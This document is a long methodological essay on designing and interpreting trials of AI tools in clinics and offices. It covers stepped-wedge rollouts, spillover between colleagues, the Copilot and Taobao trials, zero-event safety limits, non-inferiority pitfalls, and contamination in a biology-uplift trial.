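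Most analyses treat the cluster effects as random draws, which makes the weights less extreme. Kenny and colleagues measure how extreme they are with a number φ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the weights just quoted. φ rises with the number of patients in each cluster and period. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, φ is 0.34 for 10 patients and 0.72 for 50, so enrolling more patients per ward makes the weights more extreme. An analysis that ignores the similarity of patients within a cluster, which corresponds to φ = 0, has no negative weights but hardly counts long use. With four steps, its weights from shortest to longest use are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

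The Mayo trial had about seven admissions per unit in each 60-day period. About 70% of the weight falls on a unit's first 60 days with the algorithm, if the trial's intracluster correlation was 0.05 and the formula, which is for continuous outcomes, roughly holds for its yes-or-no outcome. Use beyond 180 days gets a slightly negative weight. The result would then mostly reflect how nurses responded to the messages while they were new.

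### Three remedies

Researchers can estimate a separate effect for each length of use instead of a single θ. Kenny and colleagues summarize these effects as either their average over a stated length of time or the long-term effect. With the two clinics, the estimated effect is G2 − G1 = 2 in the first period of use and G3 + G2 − 2·G1 = 8 in the second. Both estimates are correct, but the second relies on the AI affecting B in its first period of use much as it affected A in its first, because both clinics have the AI by period 3.

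This approach gives less precise estimates. If the averages in the six cells are equally precise, the standard error of the second-period effect is twice that of the single θ. The average of the two effects has a standard error about 1.5 times that of θ, so matching θ's precision would take 2.3 times as many patients. Kenny and colleagues also describe models that assume the effect changes smoothly, which recover some precision if the assumption is right.

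An easier remedy is to leave out data from just after each switch, while staff are still learning. *Integrating palliative care into respiratory care for people with advanced COPD*, the plan for a European trial without AI, sets aside 30 days for training before each hospital's switch. Longer steps have a similar purpose, and the Wisconsin investigators chose six-week steps to give the tool time to work. Neither remedy helps when a harm keeps growing, as a slow loss of skill would.

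Keeping some clusters without the AI until well after the others have switched, or for good, addresses the source of the problem. If we add a clinic C that never gets the AI and makes 20 errors in every period, the single-θ estimate becomes 2, which has the right sign but still ignores the growth. More importantly, comparing A with C in period 3 shows 8 extra errors in A without any assumptions about B. The drawback is that the hospital must give up the promise that made the design attractive, at least for a few clusters.

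### Model updates and other AI tools

Unlike a drug, software can change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann say they had no control over updates and got no notice of them, so the scribe might not have worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2.

An update reaches all users on the same date, however long they have used the tool. Researchers can separate its effect from other changes over time only if some clusters are still waiting for the AI. In the two-clinic trial, an update at the start of period 3 that adds 5 errors per hundred patients adds them in both clinics. The gap between the clinics stays the same, so the estimate of θ does too. The model includes the extra errors in the period 3 effect, as it would those from a bad winter. The estimate therefore describes only the old version, even though two of the three cells with AI used the new one.

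If the AI's effect depends only on the date, the estimate in the three-ward grid is the average of the effects in periods 2 and 3, and period 4 gets no weight. Consistent with this, *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) finds that the single-θ model is fairly robust when effects depend on the date. The paper also shows a risk in the first remedy. If the effect depends on the date but the analysis sorts it by length of use, the estimate can have the wrong sign, and the same can happen the other way round.

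AI trials may well have both kinds of change at once, because users learn to use the AI while vendors update it. Researchers could at least record which version produced each output and ask the vendor to freeze the version until the last cluster has switched. If the vendor refuses, as software-as-a-service vendors often will, the best precaution is to have some clusters still waiting for the AI when each update arrives.

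Wisconsin built a monitoring system on this idea. Every two weeks, it compared recent changes in time spent on notes, work outside working hours and use of the tool between clinicians who had the scribe and those still waiting for it. An unexplained difference would trigger an investigation. After week 13, every clinician in the trial had the scribe, so the investigators could only check whether users' own numbers had changed.

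For a pilot with 20 clinicians, a hospital simplified its note template to suit the AI and dropped the list of diagnoses that used to appear in each note. The share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring system detected no significant change because it tracked time and use but not accuracy. Professional coders found the fault by reading notes from 797 visits, and accuracy recovered after the hospital corrected the template and retrained the clinicians.

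Clinicians can also start using another AI during the trial. If everyone adopts a general chatbot in period 3, the period effect accounts for any change that is the same in both groups. But if the chatbot does part of the same job as the tool under test, it helps the waiting clinicians more, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. The trial then measures what the tool adds for people who already have a chatbot. A hospital may want to know that by then, but it is not the effect the trial was designed to measure.

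A hospital that introduces two tools itself can randomize the order in which groups get each one. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) extends the analysis to such trials and finds that a model with one constant effect per tool has the same weakness of giving unequal weights to different lengths of use.

### Contamination before the switch

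Waiting clusters know that the AI is coming, and some prepare for it. The Mayo team planned to email nurse managers before each step to prepare them. A manager who reads that the hospital wants more in-person interpreters may well remind the nurses right away. If each clinic gets a quarter of the AI's effect in the period before it switches, the two-clinic estimate shrinks by three eighths. Clinic B's early start narrows the gap in period 2, and clinic A's creates a gap in period 1 that inflates the model's estimate of the lasting difference between the clinics. Researchers can look for this by checking whether outcomes in waiting clusters start to change just before they switch, and can limit it by announcing each date as late as training allows.

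Preparation can also make the waiting period worse than ordinary practice. The Wisconsin trial excluded clinicians who were unwilling to give up a human scribe, and 12 of the 66 had used one. If any of those 12 gave up their scribe before they got the AI, they would have typed their own notes in the meantime, which would make the AI look better than it is. The clinicians who waited until week 13 may also have been disappointed, which could have affected their burnout scores.

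Staff who rotate between clusters bring the AI's effect with them, and this exposure grows as more clusters get the AI. At Mayo, 7 of the 35 units had the algorithm after the first step and 28 after the fourth. A nurse filling in on a waiting unit would have had about a one in five chance of coming from a unit with the algorithm at first, and about four in five near the end. That nurse would already know the language service's number and that its staff want calls. In a parallel trial, the share of units with AI stays the same, so this exposure doesn't keep rising.

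Units at Mayo also shared interpreters. If prompted nurses booked more of them, fewer were left for patients in waiting units. That would have made the algorithm look better, so it can't explain why the trial found no difference, whereas rotating nurses could. As more units joined, more prompted patients would also have competed for the same interpreters, so messages may have had less effect with each step.

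The Wisconsin trial was less exposed to this kind of leak because clinicians without an AI scribe still had to type their own notes, even if they had learned from a colleague how the scribe worked. The health system also controlled who had a licence.

### Stopping a rollout, and losing the comparison

At each step, if wards with the AI are doing worse than wards still waiting for it, the hospital can postpone the next switch and keep the waiting wards as a lasting comparison group. A hospital that turns on an AI everywhere at once has no waiting wards to hold back or compare against.

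A staggered rollout lets investigators catch harm before every group has the AI, but only if they plan to look for it. The Mayo trial, which its ethics board considered minimal risk, had no interim analyses and no rules for stopping early. If admissions were spread evenly, the first group of units had seen only about 47 patients by the time the second group switched, so an early analysis could have detected only a very large harm. At Wisconsin, a committee met every two weeks to weigh risks, and Afshar and colleagues describe its live dashboard as the counterpart of a drug trial's safety board.

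Harms that take longer to develop are harder to detect, because no group remains without AI at the end. In the Wisconsin trial, all 66 clinicians had the scribe from week 13 to week 24, so the trial could compare at most 12 weeks of use with clinicians still waiting. If the clinicians' grasp of patients' histories had started to slip in month five because they no longer wrote the notes themselves, the trial would have had no unaided clinicians to compare them with.

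The trial also measured little that bears directly on patients' safety. A sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so a good number must have scored well below the average. The investigators did not report accuracy scores for notes written without AI. They did compare billing codes, and the notes written with AI scored higher (6.87 against 5.94 out of 10). But clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the two sets of notes may come from different kinds of visit.

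Removing the AI becomes harder once the trial is over. Wisconsin went from 66 licences to more than 600, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, and the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35. Nearly all of the ten participants the investigators interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the AI away.

A hospital can keep its comparison group for longer, with little downside, by delaying the last step. If Wisconsin had held back its third wave for another six months, it could have compared 23 clinicians who lacked the scribe with colleagues who had used it for up to nine months, and those 23 would still have got the scribe in the end.

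## Office workers given Copilot while their teammates went without

Much office work passes between colleagues. Teammates edit the same documents, attend the same meetings and answer each other's emails, so an AI tool that one of them uses can change the work of the rest. In a large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a lottery decided who got the tool, and most workers in the trial had few close colleagues with it. The trial therefore measured what individuals do with AI when few of their close colleagues have it, and the results could be quite different at a firm that buys it for everyone.

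### The Copilot trial

Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs. Between September 2023 and April 2024, 66 firms each picked a group of employees and gave Copilot licences to a random subset. Some firms chose a single department, while others drew people from across the company. The trial covered 7,137 workers, typically in jobs such as analyst or project manager. Microsoft's software logs recorded how they spent their time for at least four months before the licences and up to 24 weeks afterwards. The results came out in 2025.

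| Per worker | Average before | Change if assigned a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours a week in scheduled video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours from starting to finishing a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents finished a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

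Time spent on email fell in the first month and stayed down, although people replied to about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings did not change. One possible reason is that people used any time Copilot saved in meetings to do more in them. The researchers found more support for another explanation, that people can reorganize their inboxes on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or cancel a meeting.

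Few of the workers' close coworkers had Copilot. The researchers used the logs to identify these coworkers as the people each worker met, emailed, called, messaged and wrote documents with most. The average worker had seven, and the median share with a Copilot licence was 11.9%. Among workers above that median, an average of 37% of close coworkers had a licence.

### What the comparison by coworkers' access can show

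The researchers split the workers at the median share of coworkers with licences and estimated the effect of a licence separately in each half. A licence saved 1.43 hours of email a week (standard error 0.25) for workers with more licensed coworkers and 1.16 hours (0.21) for those with fewer. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.27 hours has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +0.9. Shared documents were finished 54 hours sooner in one half and 18 hours sooner in the other, but chance could also explain that gap.

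The trial found no sign that Copilot helps more when coworkers have it, but it could easily have missed such an effect. If an average of 5% of coworkers had licenses in the half with fewer licensed coworkers, a straight line through the two email estimates would predict a saving of 2.0 hours a week when every coworker has Copilot, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.6 hours.

Nothing in the data supports extrapolating in a straight line to a full rollout. Suppose a team of eight holds a one-hour meeting every week. If one member has Copilot, they might skip the meeting and read the summary while the other seven still attend. If all eight have it, they might cancel the meeting and save eight hours in total. Researchers would never see a cancelled meeting in a trial where one person in eight has AI, no matter how many workers took part. A full rollout could also be worse than the trial suggests,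 for example if everyone starts sending long AI-written emails that their colleagues have to read.

The split at the median also does not measure spillover. Within each half, it compares people with and without a licence, which gives the direct effect at two different shares of licensed coworkers. To estimate spillover, the researchers would have to compare two groups of workers without Copilot, those whose coworkers had it and those whose coworkers did not. But these groups may have different jobs. Before the trial, workers in the half with more licensed coworkers spent 5.8 hours a week in video meetings, compared with 4.6 in the other half.

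### Correcting for people who ignored the lottery

Some workers who won a licence hardly used it, and some comparison workers obtained one anyway. The figure of 1.3 hours comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, so it estimates the effect of offering a licence, which is useful to a manager deciding whether to buy some. For the effect of using the tool, the researchers used the lottery as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many people use the tool but affects their work in no other way. In its simplest form, the calculation is

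effect of use = (average outcome if assigned AI − average outcome if not) ÷ (share of users if assigned AI − share of users if not)

In the Copilot trial, the lottery must have raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, since 1.29 ÷ 3.56 is 0.36.

The estimated saving per user depends on who counts as a user. The figure of 3.6 hours is based on attributing the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports a 2026 update of the trial's results, which puts the saving from being assigned Copilot at 1.4 hours a week and the saving for the 80% of licence holders who used it at about two hours. Dividing 1.4 by 0.8 gives 1.75 hours, and rounding or use by comparison workers could explain the difference.

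An invented example shows what the method can and can't correct. Suppose using AI saves three hours a week, and that 70% of the people assigned AI use it, as do 10% of the people not assigned it.

- **Without spillover,** the AI group saves 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 hours on average and the comparison group 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The intention-to-treat estimate is 1.8 hours. Dividing by 0.6, the difference in use, gives three hours, which is correct.
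- **With spillover,** suppose everyone who doesn't use AI still saves one hour, because colleagues who do use it pass on good templates. The AI group now saves 2.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 hours and the comparison group 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The intention-to-treat estimate is 1.2 hours, and dividing by 0.6 gives two.

The division corrects for comparison workers who got the tool, because researchers can count them and subtract them from the share of users. But spillover reaches workers whom the logs correctly list as non-users, so the denominator doesn't account for it. The two-hour result is the gap between users and non-users in an office that has both, which is one hour less than users gain compared with an office that has no AI.

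### Randomizing the share of AI users in each team

A two-stage design can measure the spillover effect, provided that interference stays within teams.

1. Randomly assign each team a share of AI users, such as none, half or all.
2. In the teams assigned a half, randomly choose which members get the AI.

Suppose the researchers then count errors in everyone's work and find these rates, which are invented.

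| Share of the team with AI | Members with AI | Members without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Half | 15% | 17% |
| All | 13% | |

To estimate the effects, the researchers calculate separate error rates for users and non-users in each team, then average each rate over all teams assigned the same share. Ŷ(1; α) is the average for users in teams with share α, and Ŷ(0; α) is the average for non-users in those teams.

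- Direct effect: Ŷ(1; ½) − Ŷ(0; ½) = 15 − 17, or 2 points fewer errors.
- Spillover effect: Ŷ(0; ½) − Ŷ(0; 0) = 17 − 20, or 3 points fewer.
- Full-rollout effect: Ŷ(1; 1) − Ŷ(0; 0) = 13 − 20, or 7 points fewer.

The direct and spillover effects add up to 5 points. The other 2 points come from AI users making fewer errors once their teammates also have AI (13% instead of 15%). An ordinary trial that gave AI to half of every team would measure only the direct effect, which is less than a third of what the firm would gain from buying AI for everyone.

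The precision of the spillover estimate depends on the number of teams, because stage one assigns whole teams. Its standard error is √(s₀²/k₀ + s½²/k½), where s² is the variance of the team averages in a condition and k is the number of teams in it. The direct effect compares teammates, so anything a whole team shares cancels out.

The next table gives the number of teams needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting each effect in the example. The calculation uses ten people per team and an intracluster correlation of 0.02, and it treats one worker's errors as no more alike than errors by different teammates.

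| Effect | Teams per condition, 20 tasks checked per person | Teams per condition, 200 tasks checked per person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (2 points) | 52 | 6 |
| Spillover (3 points) | 72 | 55 |
| Full rollout (7 points) | 11 | 9 |

Checking ten times as much work makes the direct effect much easier to detect, but it hardly helps detect spillover, because the differences between teams remain. If we use the larger figure for each condition, the trial with 20 tasks per person would need 72 teams without AI, 72 where half the members have it and 11 where all of them do, or about 1,550 people.

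The Copilot trial enrolled more than four times as many people, enough for about 700 teams of ten. Its firms could have run a two-stage design without buying extra licences. A firm with 150 licences to give out at random could have supplied 15 whole teams instead of 150 scattered individuals. But the firm would have needed to enrol complete teams, and some firms had picked people from many parts of the company. Some managers would also have had to accept a team with no licences.

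Three shares are the fewest that allow all these estimates, but they leave wide gaps. If meetings change only when nearly everyone on a team has AI, researchers will see no change in teams where half the members have it and a jump in teams where everyone does, without knowing at what share between the two the change happened. People may also treat the tool differently when few colleagues have it, as Raji and Liu's judge trusts a risk score differently when it appears in only some hearings.

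### When contacts cross team lines

Office workers email people in other departments, so it may be unrealistic to assume that interference stays within teams. Exposure mapping drops that assumption. Researchers list each person's contacts, then sort people into classes, for example by whether they have AI themselves and whether none, some or all of their contacts do. The method assumes that two people in the same class face the same influence from others, whichever of their contacts have AI.

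Researchers can't simply average the outcomes in each class, because people with few contacts end up in some classes far more often than people with many. If a coin flip decides who gets AI, someone with two contacts has a 1 in 4 chance that neither gets it. For someone with seven contacts, the chance that none gets it is 1 in 128. A plain average of people with no exposed contacts would therefore mostly describe people who work alone. The remedy is to weight each person by one over their chance of landing in the class. If πi(d) is person i's chance of landing in class d, the estimate is

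Ŷ(d) = [Σ Yi/πi(d)] ÷ [Σ 1/πi(d)]

with both sums taken over the people who did land in class d. The spillover effect is then the estimate for people without AI whose contacts have it, minus the estimate for people without AI whose contacts don't. Someone who could never land in one of the two classes, such as a worker with no contacts in the lottery, has to be left out of the comparison.

By the same arithmetic, a plain lottery among individuals produces little evidence about full rollout. Suppose all 7,137 Copilot workers had seven contacts each, every contact was in the lottery, and half of everyone won. Only about 28 winners would have had contacts who all won too. If a department instead gives AI to 90% of its staff, nearly half of those with seven contacts in the department (0.9⁷ = 48%) will have contacts who all have it. Where work crosses team lines, it therefore makes sense to combine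 the two methods, randomizing the share of staff given AI in each department and then grouping people by their contacts' access.

The list of each worker's contacts has to be based on data from before the lottery. A worker who starts asking Copilot instead of a colleague will have fewer contacts afterwards, so a later list would be affected by the AI as well as measuring exposure to it. The exposure classes also have to reflect how influence spreads. If advice travels mostly through managers, a count that gives every contact equal weight will measure exposure poorly.

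Microsoft has grouped its own developers in a similar way, without randomizing, to study its early-2026 rollout of command-line coding agents. Henley reports that developers had 54% higher odds of trying one of these agents, Copilot CLI, if at least 25% of their code reviewers had recently used it. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports 216% higher odds when more than a quarter of an engineer's "skip-level peers" used the tool.

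These figures may overstate how far colleagues persuade each other. Developers who review each other's code often do similar work, so a tool that suits one will tend to suit another. Whetsell and Siciliano (2024), in *Network Inference in Public Administration*, list the tendency of similar people to form ties as one of the main forces that shape networks. Their review also cites an analysis of 37 studies of interventions in social networks, 27 of them randomized, in which contamination between groups biased the results. But if even part of the pattern at Microsoft is persuasion, comparison workers whose teammates have an AI tool will be keener to get one, and more of them will succeed.

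### The closest completed trials

No published trial of an AI assistant appears to have randomized the share of users in each team. The closest trials gave AI to everyone on a team or to no one. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. A trial in preparation, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, would assign about 110 individuals and 110 pairs, again treating each pair as one unit.

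*Too Late to Prune* (2026) describes an experiment with 148 three-student teams at a Chinese university, which varied the stage of a creative task at which the whole team had AI. Students sat at partitioned desks and could communicate only through the platform's chat, so teams couldn't share anything with each other, an arrangement an office can't copy. With about 30 teams per condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Spillover onto a teammate without AI is probably smaller than that, and detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations would take about 115 teams per condition.

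Comparing pairs in which both partners have AI with pairs in which neither does gives the full-rollout effect for an isolated pair. Adding pairs in which only one partner has AI would make the experiment a small two-stage design. Each partner would also need to hand in some work separately. If the pair submits only one joint product, the partner without AI has no error rate of their own, and researchers can't separate the direct effect from the spillover.

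### Customer-service agents who work separately

Assigning AI person by person is much safer where colleagues hardly depend on each other. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a trial with 5,940 recently hired agents who answer customers by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The trial gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. It suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. A single agent was responsible for each chat. Agents on the platform worked independently, and 84% worked entirely from home, so comparison agents had little chance to overhear a good suggestion.

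With the assistant, agents identified the problem 7.9% faster, chats were 1.1% shorter, and ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. The rules on what agents could offer had not changed, so identifying the problem sooner did not let agents offer a better remedy.

The instrumental-variable estimates are about four times as large, including a rating gain of 0.18, because agents with access used the assistant in only about a quarter of chats. Comparison agents could not open the assistant, so the correction accounts only for agents who had access but didn't use it. Ni and colleagues checked the 17.9% of agents with access who never used a suggestion and found no significant change in those agents' main results. This supports the assumption that access matters only through use, but it doesn't test for spillover,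 which would appear among the comparison agents.

Some interference was still possible because all agents draw customers from one queue, so AI users who finish sooner can take chats that others would have handled. But the trial included 15.6% of the platform's official agents, and only about 7.6% of official agents had the assistant. Making their chats 1.1% shorter would free less than 0.1% of all chat time, far too little to change the comparison agents' workload. The share of users was also low in the Copilot trial, but there it was a weakness because the open question was how people work together.

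The effects varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial and lowered them by 0.28 points among the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also returned with the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that these agents used the time saved at the start of one chat to switch to others, and then replied more slowly.

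Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. In the lowest fifth, ratings of agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which almost equals the estimated effect. That estimate implies that comparison agents in the lowest fifth barely improved, although people selected for a bad month usually do better in the next one. In the top fifth, ratings of agents with the assistant fell by only 0.16, so an estimated harm of 0.28 implies that the best comparison agents improved on an unusually good month. I would want to see the comparison agents' ratings for each fifth before concluding that the assistant harms the best agents.

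### Whether one person's AI errors reach colleagues

An analyst may paste a wrong figure from an AI summary into a report, and a colleague without AI may then use it in a budget. The Copilot trial could not detect this because its logs recorded time and activity but not what people wrote. Even if the trial had counted errors, those passed on to the comparison group would have raised that group's count and made the AI look better. Deskilling may have had the same effect in colonoscopy trials.

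Suppose teams without AI make errors in 20% of their work. In teams where half the members have AI, users have an error rate of 15% and non-users 24%, because non-users inherit their teammates' mistakes. In teams where everyone has AI, the rate is 21%. A trial comparing users with non-users in the half-AI teams would show AI reducing errors by 9 percentage points, even though giving everyone AI would increase them by 1 point. A two-stage trial would detect both the 4-point increase among non-users and the 1-point increase under full rollout.

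The spillover effect is a net figure, though. If colleagues gain 3 points from picking up good habits and lose 3 points from inheriting errors, the effect is zero. Separating the gains from the losses requires tracing errors to their source, for instance by logging which passages came from the AI and having reviewers find where each mistake first appeared.

Colleagues without AI can also hide an AI's errors by catching them. In the half-AI teams, users might reach 15% only because a colleague who worked independently corrected some of their mistakes. That check weakens once everyone has the same tool, because two people who ask the same model may get the same wrong answer. Measuring this effect requires teams in which everyone has AI, so a firm worried about errors should include such teams even if it doesn't plan a full rollout yet.

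Detecting a harm as small as a 1-point rise in non-users' errors this way would take about 700 teams per condition, under the assumptions used earlier and with 20 tasks checked per person. Researchers could learn something from far fewer teams by planting known mistakes. In a simulated project, with participants who have agreed in advance to possible deception, the assistant could give one team member a few wrong figures, and the researchers could count how many end up in teammates' work.

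## What each design can and cannot show about safety

A trial can miss a harm because the harm is too rare to show up among the participants, or because it also reaches the comparison group, so that both groups do worse and the gap between them stays small. Enrolling more people solves only the first problem. The table shows how vulnerable each design is to each problem.

| Unit assigned | Main contamination that remains | Effect estimated | Harms it can reveal | Harms it misses |
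|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case or patient, with each user handling both kinds | Users carry advice, habits or lost skill into cases without AI | Direct effect for someone who has AI part of the time | Worse decisions in cases with AI | Lost skill, and over-reliance that takes constant use to develop |
| Task, from a list the user submits | Carryover, and AI-written work that later tasks build on | Effect of allowing AI on tasks people will submit | Slower work on those tasks | Harm on withheld tasks, and flaws nobody checks for |
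| Same case before and after advice | Users write the draft knowing that advice will follow | Change from draft to revised plan | Good plans that the advice made worse | Careless drafts |
| Clinician | Colleagues talk, and some have used AI before | Effect of always having AI, beside colleagues who never do | Harm from constant use, including over-reliance | Lost unaided skill, and rare harms |
| Whole clinic | Staff who move between clinics, and chatbots on phones | Close to the full-rollout effect | Harm that spreads among colleagues | Small or rare harms, because there are few clinics |
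| Clinic or ward, switching at a random date | Preparation before the switch, and staff who rotate | Mostly the effect of early use, in the usual model | Early harm, in time to halt the rollout | Harm that grows with use |
| Individual within a team | Teammates' help and errors | Direct effect at the trial's share of AI users | Harm to AI users' own work | Harm to their teammates |
| Share of AI users in each team, then individuals | Contact between teams | Direct, spillover and full-rollout effects | Harm to teammates without AI | Rare harms, unless there are very many teams |

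A hospital can use the table to choose a design that fits the harm that worries it most. If it fears that an AI gives confident wrong advice about unusual patients, it can randomize patients, because wrong advice mostly harms the patient it is about. If it fears that doctors will examine patients less carefully once they have the AI all day, it needs to compare doctors who always have the AI with doctors who never do. That comparison can't show how the doctors who always have the AI would manage if the system went down, unless the hospital also switches it off for a random few percent of their patients.

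The limits in the table also apply when interpreting a finished trial. Even the 48 pooled colonoscopy trials provide almost no evidence on whether AI erodes endoscopists' skill, because in most of them the same endoscopists worked with and without AI.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety

Suppose an AI raises treatment failures from 2.0% to 2.5% of patients. A trial as large as the one in Kenya, with about 4,650 patients per group and a design effect of 1.5, would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. Penda Health handles 400,000 visits a year, so such an AI would cause about 2,000 extra failures there annually.

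Researchers can also count the harms that reviewers attribute to the AI. In the Kenyan trial, that count was zero among 4,693 patients in the AI group. To see what a count of zero rules out, let p be each patient's risk of an attributable harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)^n. The largest risk that would still produce a count of zero 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

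If none of n patients has a given adverse event, the upper 95% limit on the risk of that event is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember this rule when they read reports of complication rates of zero. The rule works for more than about 30 patients.

For the Kenyan AI group, 3/4,693 is about 6 harms in 10,000 patients. At Penda's volume, a risk just under this limit would mean about 250 attributable harms a year. Two assumptions make even this figure optimistic:

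- **Independent patients.** If harms cluster by clinician as strongly as the researchers assumed for treatment failures, 4,693 patients provide only as much information as about 3,100, and the limit rises to about 10 in 10,000.
- **Perfect reviewers.** If reviewers recognise only half of the harms that the AI causes, the limit doubles to about 13 in 10,000.

Contamination doesn't affect the 3/n limit, because the calculation uses only the AI group. But the limit covers only harms that reviewers can trace to the AI, which leaves out much of the harm from over-reliance. Comparing all hospitalizations and deaths in the two groups doesn't require tracing causes, but it is much less precise. Agweyu and colleagues' confidence interval does not rule out about 34 extra hospitalizations or deaths per 10,000 patients.

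The University of Birmingham called the tool safe. It could have announced instead that reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients, a result compatible with a risk of up to about 6 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients with no serious harm attributed to the tool.

### Why contamination helps a harmful AI pass a non-inferiority trial

A non-inferiority trial is a better way to test safety, because the researchers must state in advance the most extra harm they would accept, called the margin. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval for the extra harm lies below the margin, so a small, uninformative trial usually fails.

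Contamination makes a harmful AI more likely to pass a safety trial. Suppose doctors make errors with 20% of patients without AI, and a hospital would accept fewer than 2 extra errors per hundred patients. If we ignore clustering, a trial with about 8,400 patients per group gives an AI that causes no extra errors a 90% chance of passing. An AI that causes 2 extra errors per hundred should pass only 2.5% of the time. But if doctors carry bad habits from using the AI over to comparison patients, the measured difference shrinks, so the AI passes more often.

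Let M be the margin, Δ the true harm, c the share of the harm that reaches the comparison group, and SE the standard error. The chance of passing is Φ[(M − (1 − c)Δ)/SE − 1.96], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Share of the harm that reaches the comparison group | Extra errors per hundred that the trial measures | Chance of passing with 8,400 patients per group | Chance of passing with 33,600 patients per group |
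|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 16% | 49% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 37% | 90% |

Enrolling more patients makes the problem worse, because a larger trial measures the diluted harm more precisely and so gives stronger apparent evidence that the harm is below the margin.

When users carry AI advice into the comparison group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. This makes it harder to show that the AI is better, but easier to show that it is non-inferior, so a vendor running a non-inferiority trial improves its chances by doing little to keep the AI away from the comparison group. Using the AI can also erode users' skills, and an AI can be found non-inferior because it has made the comparison group perform worse.

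Low use also makes a harmful AI look safer. In the British trial of a tool for joint and back pain, clinicians opened the tool for 8.6% of eligible patients. If opening such a tool added 10 errors per hundred patients, the average increase across all eligible patients would be only 0.86 per hundred, and the tool would pass the smaller trial in the table nearly half the time. Intention-to-treat analysis is cautious when a trial is testing for benefit but lenient when it is testing for harm. A non-inferiority trial should therefore also report results by actual use, although that comparison is no longer randomized.

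Researchers can also tighten the margin. If they believe that at most 30% of any harm could reach the comparison group, they can test against 1.4 extra errors instead of 2. An AI that causes 2 extra errors then passes at most 2.5% of the time, as intended, but the trial needs about twice as many patients.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

AI developers also run trials to find out whether a model would help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. One group gets the model and the other gets only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Finding no difference between the groups is reassuring, so these trials have the same weakness as non-inferiority trials. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, they do better, which narrows the gap between the groups and can make a risky model look harmless.

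Let R be the true ratio of success rates with and without AI, and suppose a share c of the comparison group gets the full benefit of AI. The measured ratio is then

m = R/(1 + c(R − 1))

If AI triples the success rate and one in five comparison participants uses it, the measured ratio is 2.1. If half of them use it, the ratio is 1.5.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants worked on a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and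 OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The researchers went to unusual lengths to keep AI out of the comparison group:

- Participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided. Filters on the devices and the network blocked AI sites, including AI summaries in search results.
- Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging.
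- The two groups worked in separate rooms.
- The rules forbade the comparison group from using AI for help with the tasks at any time, and forbade everyone from studying the tasks outside the sessions.

In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 comparison participants admitted to using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the comparison group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting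 a tripling.

Measures of partial progress were more informative. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a model that pooled all the tasks, the estimated typical improvement in success was 1.4 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI did not substantially increase completion but was associated with a modest benefit.

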